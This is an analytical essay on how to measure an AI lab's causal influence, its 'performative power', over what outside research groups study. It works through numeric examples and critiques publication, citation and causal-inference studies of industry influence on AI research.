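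Suppose 100 groups each work entirely on topic A or topic B. The lab's action moves 20 groups from A to B and 10 from B to A.

| | On A with the action | On B with the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A without the action | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On B without the action | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Thirty groups each change by 1 and the other seventy do not change, so the average change per group is 0.30. If this is the only action in F, P_topic is also 0.30. The field's totals change by only 0.10, which is half the summed difference in shares, as A's share falls from 60% to 50% and B's rises from 40% to 50%.

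The shift in the totals is thus only a lower bound on P_topic, just as the difference in click rates was in search, and in research P_topic could be much higher than the bound. If the totals shift from 60–40 to 50–50, as few as 10 groups may have moved, or as many as 90, with 50 going one way and 40 the other. Bibliometric measures that count papers by topic would show the same shift in both cases.

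The 0.30 is the relevant number for someone worried that researchers are giving up their own judgement, since 30 groups are doing something they would not otherwise have done. If the worry is that the field will neglect topic A, the relevant number is the 0.10.

An average of 0.30 could result from 30 of 100 groups changing topic completely, or from all 100 moving 30% of their effort. The second shift is probably easier to reverse, because every group keeps some expertise in its old topic.

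The result also depends on how finely the investigator divides the topics. Kotseruba and colleagues sorted their papers into 20 topics, such as face recognition and object tracking. Under that division, a group that swapped one object-tracking method for another would not count as having moved. Merging topics can lower the measured distance but never raise it. The formula also counts a move to a neighbouring topic as much as a move to an unrelated one. An investigator could correct this by giving moves between similar topics less weight.

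### What groups work on and what the work pays

P_topic describes what groups do, but the lab retrains its predictor on data about payoffs. Suppose these data have one row per research direction, containing a fixed description of the direction and the share of recent projects in it that succeeded. The investigator can measure the lab's power over these data, P_payoff, by using the directions as the units, their success rates as the outcomes, and the absolute difference between success rates as the distance.

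P_topic and P_payoff can each be zero when the other is large. If 30 of 100 groups change topic but projects in A still succeed 40% of the time and projects in B 30%, then P_topic is 0.30 and P_payoff is zero. If instead the lab releases a free tool that raises B's success rate to 45% and no group changes topic, then P_topic is zero and P_payoff is (0 + 0.15)/2 = 0.075.

Often the first kind of change will cause the second. Suppose B is crowded, and its success rate falls by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of the field's effort it gains. In the 100-group example, B gains 10 points, so its success rate falls by 4 percentage points. The 20 groups that in effect trade places don't affect this calculation, because it depends only on the totals. They could still matter if the groups leaving B were the ones that maintained its shared software.

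Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term "outcome performativity" for cases in which a prediction changes outcomes but not features. A record in which descriptions stay fixed while success rates change meets that part of the definition. The theory also assumes that each case responds only to its own prediction. As they point out, this assumption can fail even in their example of schools that help students at risk of not graduating, because extra help for one student may leave less for another. It can also fail in research, where a high score for B can draw groups away from A and change A's success rate, although A's score has not changed.

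Topics and payoffs are harder to separate cleanly if the lab's record has one row per project, as in the biased-coin example. When groups move from A to B, the record contains fewer A projects and more B projects, even if the success rates stay the same. The outcome used to calculate P must therefore include both a project's features and its result. The bound that Hardt and colleagues proved on the gains from steering has the same requirement, so a small P_topic alone does not show that a lab has little to gain. The later conversion from P to the sensitivity ε also needs a P that covers the training data.

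Some forecasters predict a measure of attention. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) grouped papers into research communities and predicted which would grow exceptionally over the next three years. If an influential lab used such a forecast and other groups followed the lab, their papers would count as part of the predicted growth.

A forecast can make itself come true especially easily when the threshold for success is low. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes AUGUR, a system that predicts new topics from increasing collaboration between existing ones. A topic counted as having emerged once it had five publications. A topic with three papers would therefore qualify if two groups each wrote one more because of the forecast. In the early years of the test data, up to 86% of AUGUR's predictions were right.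 The test was retrospective, so the forecasts could not have influenced the topics. If a forecaster that people follow were equally accurate, its accuracy might come partly from steering the field.

### Cases where influence is hard to assign

Suppose new hardware makes one kind of model much cheaper to train, and both the lab and the field turn to it. P correctly leaves out the movement that the hardware would have caused anyway, because it happens whatever the lab does. If 25 of 100 groups would have switched without the lab and its involvement brings in five more, the lab's effect is 0.05. In a similar example from Cheng and colleagues, a rise in the price of Bitcoin leads more people to watch online videos about cryptocurrency, whatever the video site recommends.

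The definition doesn't count changes that a common cause would have produced without the lab, but data may not separate those changes from the lab's influence. Kotseruba and colleagues found that topic trends in computer vision were similar in industry and academia. Firms may have influenced academics, academics may have influenced firms, or both may have responded to the same opportunities. One possible common cause is the way a field judges success. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research up to 2021, argues that the field made its most dramatic progress after external actors set its agenda and established narrow evaluation systems. A new benchmark from a funding agency could move the lab and the field in the same direction at once. If the lab wrote the benchmark, releasing it is one of the lab's actions, so P should include the effect.

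A second difficulty is that when another lab would have published the same result later, the size of the effect depends on how the outcome is measured. Suppose the first lab publishes on 1 January and 20 of 100 groups immediately switch to building on the result. If it had not published, a rival would have done so on 1 July, and the same 20 groups would have switched then. The effect is 0.20 if measured on 1 April and zero if measured on 31 December. If the outcome is how each group divided its effort over the whole year, the effect is 0.10, because the 20 groups each spent half the year differently.

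All three figures are correct for their own horizons. Measured on the last day of the year, the lab did not determine where the field ended up. But if the lab refitted its predictor in April, the data it used would reflect its own publication, whatever the rival planned for July. And if the 20 groups adopted the first lab's software during those six months and kept using it after the rival published, a measurement at the end of the year should include that difference.

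The field may also move because the lab's result is true and useful. P includes this movement in full, since it depends on whether the action changed what groups do, whatever their reasons. This is appropriate for retraining, because the data shift just as much when groups follow good evidence as when they follow fashion.

Some of that movement is a response to the result itself rather than deference to the lab, and changing the baseline can separate the two. Suppose no groups would move if the lab kept the result to itself, 12 would move if the result appeared anonymously, and 20, including those 12, would move if it appeared under the lab's name. Publishing under its own name then has an effect of 0.20 compared with silence but only 0.08 compared with anonymous publication, so the effect of the lab's name is 0.08. Some of that deference may still be reasonable, because a good record is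 evidence that a new result will hold up.

*Performative Power in Science*, a philosophy paper, uses "performative power" for something close to this last comparison. It means the ability of a scientific representation, such as a prediction, to influence events. If an ordinary person predicts that a bank will collapse tomorrow, probably nothing happens, but the same prediction from an influential economic think tank may have serious effects. In the machine-learning literature, the power instead belongs to the organisation and covers every action in the stated set.

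The last case is a lab that keeps its choices secret but hires people from other groups. Suppose it decides to back topic B and recruits the leaders of 10 outside groups that work on B. Six of those groups cannot continue without their leaders and move to topic A. If the field has 100 groups, the effect is 0.06, although the lab has published nothing. P includes this effect if the action set includes hiring, but misses it if the set contains only publications. Hiring should be included when measuring how the lab affects the field, because it changed what six groups study. Here, the lab's decision to back B reduces outside work on B. P would be the same if the six groups had moved towards B, because it measures how far groups move and ignores the direction.

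Secrecy also limits what outsiders can respond to. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote a remark that people are unlikely to react to a model's exact parameters unless most of them are data scientists. AI researchers nearly fit that exception, but they never see a secret model's parameters, so they can react only to what the lab's hiring and publications reveal.

A lab might also choose what to reveal. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) separates the model an institution uses from the one it chooses to disclose. Similarly, the description of a lab's action should include both how the lab uses its predictor and what it tells outsiders. A lab could announce a programme on A while hiring for B, and the announcement and the hiring could push groups in different directions.

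### The objection that P can be made arbitrarily large

P is the largest effect of any action in F, so an investigator who wants a larger value can keep adding actions to F. A rich lab could offer every group ten times its budget to change topic, announce a fabricated breakthrough, or withdraw a tool on which most of the field depends. Actions like these might bring P_topic close to its upper limit of 1. If F includes anything the lab could do, P mostly reflects which actions the investigator thought of.

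P is meaningful only for a stated action set. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe performative power as a family of definitions, and the meaning of each depends on the choices behind it. A researcher might report the following results for one lab.

| Actions in the set | P_topic |
|---|---|
| Choosing which finished results to publish | 0.04 |
| The above, and releasing or withdrawing tools | 0.12 |
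| The above, and awarding up to €50 million in grants | 0.30 |
| The above, and paying any sum to any group | 0.95 |

These figures are consistent because they measure different things. The first reflects the lab's editorial choices, while the last mostly reflects how researchers respond to unlimited money. A comparison between two labs would be fair only if it used the same row for both.

The choice of F can determine whether P is zero. Hardt and colleagues studied two competing firms that accept or reject applicants, who can pay to raise their scores and who choose the firm with the lower threshold. At equilibrium, each firm's P is zero if F contains only thresholds at which the firm does not lose money. If one firm raises its threshold, the applicants go to the other. But a firm willing to lose money could lower its threshold, and applicants would then spend less on raising their scores.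 Adding those lower thresholds to F would make P positive, even though the firms and applicants had not changed.

Stating the set of actions makes the number meaningful, but an investigator can still choose a set to suit a conclusion. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that the investigator makes this choice and needs substantial knowledge of the domain to do so. In a study of a research lab, the investigator could commit to a list of actions before looking at the data, include only actions that comparable labs have taken, and report the effect of each action as well as the largest effect. Readers could then ignore any action they thought far-fetched.

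The objection is weaker when applied to something a lab has already done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that P can be applied retrospectively to observed conduct. If the question is how a particular release in March changed the field, F contains one action and there is no larger effect to search for, though the investigator still has to defend the baseline.

Retraining also narrows the choice of F, which should then contain only the predictors the lab could use, each combined with its existing rule for turning scores into budgets, jobs and publications. F would include paying every group to change topic only if some score would lead the lab to do it. If the lab changed the rule, for example by doubling the staff it assigns to the highest-scoring direction, P could rise even if the set of possible predictors stayed the same.

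## What publication and citation data show about lab influence

Most studies of companies' influence on AI research count models, papers, citations or phrases. These counts show who produces AI research and whose work other researchers mention, which helps identify labs that might have a large effect. But P also depends on what the field would have done if a lab had acted differently, which the counts don't show.

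### Shares of models and papers

In 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a widely cited account of industry's lead in AI. Eastwood writes in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, that they found companies built 96% of the largest AI models, by parameter count, and 91% of the leading benchmark models. Company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. About 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier.

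According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%), and academia produced one. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, based on criteria such as technical advances or high citation rates, so the list does not cover every model.

Industry's share of papers is much smaller and depends on which papers a study includes. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) matched papers from a wider range of journals, conferences and archives to their authors' employers. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites a count from two prestigious machine-learning conferences,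 ICML and NeurIPS.

| Papers | What links a paper to industry | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications worldwide | Authors' sector | 2024 | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| Ten leading conferences | Acknowledged company funding | 2022 | 9% | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| ICML and NeurIPS | A Big Tech author | 2018–19 | 47% | Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues |
| 166,455 AI papers | A Big Tech author | Up to 2020 | Just over 2% | Giziński and colleagues |

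The gap between 47% and 2% is probably due in part to the largest companies concentrating on a few prestigious conferences. Definitions also matter, because a paper by a company's own employees may have no grant to acknowledge, and Gnewuch and Ruas would then count it as unfunded. By their measure, industry's share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020 before falling to 9%. They suggest that companies have begun to publish elsewhere. Meta, for example, released its report on the LLaMA model only as a preprint.

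Publication databases have the weakest coverage of some of today's most important labs. Giziński and colleagues leave OpenAI and Anthropic out of their list of 17 Big Tech companies, and they note that standard databases omit much of what such labs publish.

### Citations to company research

Researchers cite company papers more often than academic ones. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that AI preprints with a company author averaged about 26 citations, compared with about 14 for other preprints. Their regression implies that company papers receive about 2.1 times as many citations after allowing for a paper's year, topics and number of institutions.

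Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar pattern for funding. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Their headline comparison, that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact against 4% and 2% in the other groups, is less reliable. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. A group has an index of h if h of its papers have at least h citations each. The index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method tends to give smaller groups higher percentages, and industry-funded papers were by far the smallest group. They also interpret a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as 13.3% of the variance, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

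Even a large gap in citations between industry and academic papers might have little to do with the companies. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that companies hire academics who are already successful. They might have been cited as often if they had stayed at a university. Free software could also explain the gap. Kotseruba and colleagues found a strong preference for citing industry papers in computer vision, but they ruled out this explanation there because academic papers provided code just as often.

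Gnewuch and Ruas also divide each group's share of citations by its share of papers. A group with 10% of the papers and 15% of the citations would score 1.5. Industry-funded papers had risen above 1 by 2021. Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded work about 2 percentage points more than average. But papers with other funding and papers with no funding each cited their own group by a larger margin above average, so industry-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure.

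Labs differ widely in ways that industry-wide averages don't show. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compares companies using 66,175 publications from 2010 to 2023. Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of publications but had far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft. The paper also records which earlier innovations were used in each of the ten largest publicly documented language models. OpenAI's innovations appeared about a third as often as Google's, which included the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

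Adoption is better evidence of influence than citation, because a group that adopts a method has changed its own work. However, the adoption count appears to include companies' use of their own innovations, whereas P covers only outsiders. The count also doesn't show how soon someone else would have developed a similar method.

Citations can miss influence too. Stanford HAI reports that industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of those of 2024, even as its share of notable models grew. Part of this drop may come from how papers are classified. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of them must have been counted as joint work rather than industry work. But companies also influence research through the models themselves. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, 45 were available through an interface that lets outsiders run them on the developer's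 computers. A group that reorganises its work around such a model may have no research paper to cite.

### Whether companies narrow AI research

Klinger and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether companies reduce the range of topics that AI researchers study. They collected AI papers from the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and used a statistical model to group words that occur together into topics, keeping 557 of them. They measured diversity in three ways. Two measures depend on how evenly research is spread across topics, and both rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third depends only on how different the topics are from one another, and it changed more smoothly.

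In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors were less diverse than the others on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and hardware, and did less work on health, ethics and law.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, allowing for how much each published. Companies' research was narrower in most versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 5 of 18. Some of the organisations with the narrowest research were universities that often work with companies, such as Stanford and MIT. These collaborations may have narrowed the universities' research, or companies may have sought out universities that already specialised in deep learning.

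Other studies give the claim mixed support. Kotseruba and colleagues found similar topic trends in academia and industry, which could have several explanations. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* found that academic and industry papers used terms about social impact almost equally often, with a difference of 3.1%. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields of study, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers.

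In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) searched about 9,250 papers with published code for signs that academics had adopted industry's habits. Purely academic teams still worked differently from teams with company members. Mixed teams resembled industry in their research questions and practices, and they were more successful with both papers and code. The resemblance could mean that companies pull their academic partners towards their own way of working, or that academics who already worked that way chose company partners.

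If companies narrow the range of research, they may do so by amplifying topics that others started. *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* (2021) reports that 89.8% of computer science topics first appeared in academic papers, 3.0% in industry papers and 7.2% in industry patents. Academic papers preceded industry patents by an average of 6.7 years. But if academics wrote nine-tenths of all these documents, they would come first on about nine-tenths of topics by chance. Being first is also different from moving the field. Two university groups might study a method for ten years before a lab shows that it works at scale and fifty more groups take it up.

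Diversity can also fall without anyone changing topic. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, 100 on each of ten topics, and newcomers then add 9,000 papers a year on one of those topics. Diversity drops sharply even though the original researchers are doing what they did before. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that, for similar reasons, some of their measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing research community.

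### How phrases spread through citations

Giziński and colleagues tried to measure the spread of ideas more directly. They treated each phrase in a paper's abstract as a "meme", a piece of culture that people copy, and used citations to trace how it might have travelled. Their measure, which Tobias Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2014, has three parts:

- **Frequency** is the share of all papers that use the phrase.
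- **The sticking factor** is the share of papers using the phrase among those that cite at least one paper that uses it.
- **The sparking factor** is the share of papers using the phrase among those that cite no paper that uses it.

The meme score is a phrase's frequency multiplied by its sticking factor and divided by its sparking factor. A phrase scores highly if it is common and tends to appear in papers that cite others containing it, but rarely in papers that don't.

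Giziński and colleagues illustrate the meme score with six papers. Papers 1, 2 and 3 use a phrase, so its frequency is 3/6, or 1/2. Papers 2, 4 and 5 each cite a paper that uses the phrase, but only paper 2 uses it itself, so the sticking factor is 1/3. Papers 1, 3 and 6 cite no such paper, but papers 1 and 3 use the phrase, so the sparking factor is 2/3. The meme score is 1/2 × (1/3)/(2/3), or 0.25.

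They then conditioned the sticking factor on affiliation by counting only citations to papers that use the phrase and come from a given kind of author. Suppose a Big Tech company wrote papers 1 and 3. Paper 2 cites paper 1 and repeats the phrase, while paper 5 cites paper 3 without repeating it. The sticking factor conditioned on Big Tech is then 1/2.

In the real data, 251 phrases had a meme score above 0.25 and appeared more than 20 times. Medical terms were the largest category, with 70 phrases. About 80% of the phrases were meaningful, and the rest included words such as "paper" and "results".

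Giziński and colleagues conclude that the most contagious ideas divide about equally among Big Tech, academia and mixed teams. Across all phrases, sticking factors did not differ significantly between academia and Big Tech. But when they compared the same phrases across groups, they stuck best when the cited paper came from Big Tech and worst when it came from academia.

Both results can be true because academics write about many things that Big Tech does not. Suppose one phrase has a sticking factor of 0.5 when it comes from Big Tech and 0.4 when it comes from academia. Suppose also that a second phrase, used only by academics, has a sticking factor of 0.6. Each group then averages 0.5, even though Big Tech does better on the only phrase they share.

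Small samples may explain some of Big Tech's advantage. Only about 0.5% of the papers, or roughly 830, came from Big Tech alone, and the comparison across all phrases left out sticking factors of zero. Suppose a phrase has a true sticking factor of 10% whoever uses it. If 500 papers cite academic uses of the phrase, the estimate will be close to 10%. If only five papers cite Big Tech's uses, the estimate will often be zero, and the nonzero estimates will average about 24%. If the comparison of shared phrases also left out zeros, it would favour Big Tech even if authors copied every group equally.

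### The dispute over domination

Giziński and colleagues argue that talk of Big Tech dominating AI research is oversimplified. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues take the opposite view. Their paper, *Position*, argues that Big Tech's "growing and disproportionate influence" is a strong cause of irresponsible AI development. ICML accepted a later version of the paper in 2026.

The best argument for Giziński and colleagues is that a company's presence is poor evidence of its influence. Earlier studies often counted a paper with one Big Tech author and nine academics as a Big Tech paper, then used the number of such papers to measure power. Giziński and colleagues separated out the mixed teams and examined whether other authors repeated a paper's ideas. Their broad sample also included medicine and security, where academics produce much of the work and many of the ideas that spread.

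Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues can reply that much of a company's influence does not come through citations. Companies sponsor the main conferences, and their employees held 7 of the 12 seats on the 2025 NeurIPS board. The share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also argue that companies promote the idea that progress comes from larger models and more data, which suits them because they have the largest models and the most data. Ahmed says in Eastwood's article that postdoctoral researchers are likely to follow industry's lead if industry's benchmarks prevail.

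The two sides partly describe different things. A company could dominate research on large language models while having little effect on how hospitals use AI to read scans. Giziński and colleagues' data end in 2020, before ChatGPT, so they are limited evidence of companies' influence today. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite the Giziński study as evidence that Big Tech sets the agenda, although its conclusion supports the opposite view.

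Giziński and colleagues are right that publication shares do not establish domination, but their results are too uncertain to rule it out. *Irresponsible AI* shows that companies have many opportunities to influence research, but a seat on a conference board does not show how much a company changes what outside groups work on.

### A proposed index of AI power

The AI Power Disparity Index is a proposal to combine several kinds of power in one framework. It would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair of groups, A and B, it would describe six aspects of A's power over B:

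| Aspect | Example for a company and a university |
|---|---|
| Bases: A's resources | Money, data, computing power |
| Means: how A uses them | Grants, job offers, access to models |
| Scope: what A can affect in B's behaviour | Choice of research topic |
| Degree: how much A changes the probability of each action | A topic's chance of being chosen rises from 20% to 35% |
| Cost to A | The price of the grants |
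| Cost to B of complying | Giving up earlier work |

The "degree" is the closest of these to P. It comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. But the index defines influence as a change in the direction A wants, whereas P counts changes in any direction.

The index has no values yet. Its designers recommend having experts from all four groups choose the indicators, questioning them repeatedly until their answers stop changing. Their agreement would not show what academics would have done without a company's grants. Some of the likely indicators, such as funding and computing power, measure a company's resources and so have the same weakness as publication shares. The designers also warn against reducing power to a single number, because a large budget and a strong effect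 on behaviour are not interchangeable.

### Why none of these figures estimates P

A lab's share of research can be higher or lower than its power over the field. Suppose a lab writes 40% of the papers on a topic, but the 100 outside groups would follow their funders' priorities whatever the lab did. The lab's performative power over what groups work on, P_topic, is zero. Another lab writes one paper in a thousand but releases a free dataset with it, and 25 of the 100 groups change topic to use the data. That lab's P_topic is at least 0.25.

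Citations have the same problem. Some groups cite a paper because it led them to a topic, while others had already chosen the topic and needed to mention earlier work. The table gives an invented example for a field of 100 groups.

| | Groups that cite the paper | Would have chosen the topic anyway | Changed topic because of the paper | Effect on topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 80 | 78 | 2 | 0.02 |
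| Paper B | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.15 |

Paper A has four times as many citations but less than a seventh of the effect. These figures could also be too low, since a group that abandons a topic because it can't compete with a lab's computing power may never cite the lab.

The same objection applies to the sticking factor. Authors who cite a paper about "adversarial attacks" are usually working on adversarial attacks already, so many of them would have used the phrase without reading that paper. The sparking factor does not correct for this, because it is calculated from papers that cite no work using the phrase, most of which are about something else. A paper that cites both a Big Tech and an academic source for a phrase also counts towards both groups' sticking factors, even if one of the sources made no difference.

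Trends over time do not give even a lower bound on P_topic, because they do not compare the field with and without the lab's action at the same date. Klinger and colleagues compare different years, and hardware, funding and the number of researchers all changed over that period.

They call their analysis descriptive and suggest studying next whether researchers change topics after moving into industry, and whether organisations do so after starting to work with companies. Records of what each group worked on before and after would be much more informative than totals. But groups that choose to work with a company may already have been changing direction, so such a study would also need a causal design to estimate what they would have done otherwise.

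## Estimating a lab's causal effect on a field

Nobody can observe what outside groups would have worked on if a lab had acted differently, so researchers usually infer it from similar topics that the lab's action did not affect. They have used this approach to study prizes, the deaths of leading scientists and the release of AI models. None of the studies described here reports a value of P, but some estimate effects that an investigator could use to derive a lower bound on it.

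### Comparing a topic with similar topics

The usual method is difference-in-differences. The investigator measures how much the affected topic changed, then subtracts the change in similar topics over the same period.

Suppose a lab releases a tool for one topic. Over the next two years, the topic's share of papers from outside the lab rises from 4% to 9%. Five matched topics, which had been growing at the same rate before the release, each rise from 4% to 6%.

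| | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic with the release | 4% | 9% | 5 |
| Average matched topic | 4% | 6% | 2 |
| Estimated effect of the release | | | 3 |

The estimate implies that the topic would have reached 6% without the release. Topic shares add up to 100%, so the other topics together must have lost the same 3 points. If the same groups would have published about the same number of papers either way, and if papers reflect effort, P_topic is at least 0.03 for any action set that includes the release. It could be much higher, because groups that swap topics with each other leave the totals unchanged.

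The subtraction gives the right answer only if the topics would have changed by the same amount without the release, an assumption called parallel trends. An investigator can check whether the topics moved together before the release, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting share. Suppose the matched topics had risen from 2% to 3%, while the treated topic rose from 4% to 9%. Without the release, the treated topic would have reached 5% if it had also gained one point, or 6% if it had also grown by half, so the estimated effect would be 4 points or 3. Matching topics on their starting share avoids this ambiguity.

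Sometimes no single topic has grown like the treated one. A weighted mix of topics could then serve as the comparison. For a topic that had been gaining 1.5 points a year, this could be an equal mix of topics gaining 1 and 2 points. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate how many papers the mathematics section of the preprint server arXiv would have listed in 2026. It uses a weighted mix of other sections, with weights based on data from 2018 to 2025.

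### Prizes and the growth of topics

A lab that backs a topic signals that the topic is promising, much as a prize does. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which its winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate in each of the ten years before the prize. They compared growth on six measures, including papers, citations and newcomers.

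Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers than their matches and 37% more new entrants. The gap began to open in the year after the award. Government grants do not seem to explain it, since funding from the US National Institutes of Health stayed flat in the 2,853 topics where Jin and colleagues could check it. About 46% of the entrants were publishing for the first time, so much of the growth came from people choosing a first topic instead of leaving an old one. P would count these people only if the investigator had listed potential entrants among the units.

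Jin and colleagues report a statistical association and do not claim that prizes caused the growth. Prize committee members may know from conferences and unpublished work that a topic is about to grow quickly. Matching topics on their growth over the ten years before the prize would not remove that advantage. The average is also a poor guide to any one award, because only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches.

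### What happens after a star scientist dies

A scientist's death is unlikely to depend on how promising their topic is, whereas prize committees choose which topics to honour. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by keywords, titles and abstracts to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on a paper's journal, year, citations and number of authors, and on the scientist's age.

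After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

The small total is the net of larger movements in opposite directions. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so the decline in their output removed roughly 2% of a subfield's papers, while growth among other scientists added roughly 8%. Ignoring sign, the two changes sum to about 10%, twice the net effect. An investigator studying a lab could similarly separate the groups likely to follow it from those likely to avoid it, and add up the sizes of their average responses. This would still give a lower bound on P_topic, but a higher one than the change in the field's totals gives.

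Much of the new work came from scientists in other fields, and it was unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number of their least-cited papers did not increase. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. A dominant lab might deter outside groups from a topic in the same way, and P would include that effect if the action set contained leaving the topic.

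The deaths can be used to estimate the effect of losing a star scientist. A lab's decision to leave a topic is different because the lab's staff are still there, can explain their reasons and may come back. The life sciences also consist largely of small, fairly separate subfields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently.

### When the comparison topics respond too

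Close matches make parallel trends more plausible, but they also make interference more likely. For example, *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) studied the rise of deep learning using 318,061 papers from AI conferences. Papers tagged as being about neural networks were the treated group, and the rest were the comparison group. The study dated the intervention, the rise of deep learning, to 2012, when a neural network greatly improved on earlier results in an image-recognition contest, and compared the five years before with the five years after.

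Deep learning increased publications by an estimated 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing, compared with 4% to 6% in the four other areas studied. However, the two groups of papers being compared were already on different trends before 2012 in all of these areas except classical AI. The percentages are also hard to interpret because they are calculated as a difference between base-2 logarithms. If 42% means a difference of 0.42 on that scale, the ordinary percentage increase would be about 34%.

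The comparison group was also affected by the treatment. Someone who wrote about neural networks in 2014 might otherwise have written a different kind of vision paper for the same conference. Each switch adds a paper to the treated group and removes one from the comparison group, so the estimate counts it twice. Ochiai and Matsuo acknowledge that the groups may have affected each other. Their result also concerns a method that many organisations developed, so it does not identify any one lab's influence.

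The same double counting could affect the example of the lab's tool. Suppose that without the release, the treated topic and each of the five matched topics would have reached 6.5%, and that the release moved half a point from each matched topic to the treated one. The release then added 2.5 points to the treated topic, but the estimate is 3 points because it adds the matched topics' average loss to that gain. The correct lower bound on P_topic is then 0.025. If the investigator had used only one matched topic, and that topic had supplied the entire gain, the estimate would have been double the true effect.

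Interference can also make an effect look too small. If the tool had been useful in the matched topics and raised each by half a point, those topics would have reached only 5.5% without it, and the true effect on the treated topic would be 3.5 points.

The closest matches may be papers that cite each other. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2022), in *Twin Papers*, collected 87,396 such pairs in computer science. The two papers in a pair usually appeared within a year of each other, on similar topics and from nearby research communities. An investigator could compare a lab's paper with a twin from a university to see how many more groups followed the lab's paper. But readers of one twin will often find the other through its references, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that twins affect each other's impact.

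Choosing more distant comparisons reduces this problem. Azoulay and colleagues removed any comparison subfield whose starting paper was closely related to the dead scientist's. But the more distant a comparison topic is, the less reason we have to think it would have followed the same trend.

### Releases by a single lab

The best evidence about one lab comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Its accuracy surprised researchers when the lab presented it in late 2020, and in July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose structures were already known from experiments with proteins whose structures were not. AlphaFold2 added little new information about the first group, which made up 8% of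 the roughly 570,000 proteins in the sample.

Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. New papers about these proteins were much more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers, which suggests that the predictions caused at least part of the change. Early-stage drug research showed no similar shift. The number of structures that laboratories solved by experiment barely changed, although many people had expected AlphaFold2 to replace that work.

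*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) used differences in how well AlphaFold2 predicted each protein to estimate its effect on experimental work. For proteins that AlphaFold2 could predict with high confidence throughout, the rate at which laboratories deposited experimental structures rose by 41%, and deposits on proteins they had already studied rose by 64%. Laboratories did not solve more proteins for the first time, and the ones they did solve were more often close relatives of proteins already solved.

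A 41% rise is surprising because Hill and Stein found that total deposits stayed nearly constant. One possible explanation is that laboratories switched from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. Suppose each type had 100 deposits a year, and AlphaFold2 moved 17 from the poorly predicted type to the well-predicted type. Deposits of well-predicted proteins would grow by only 17%, to 117, and the total would not change. But 117 is 41% more than the 83 deposits left for poorly predicted proteins.

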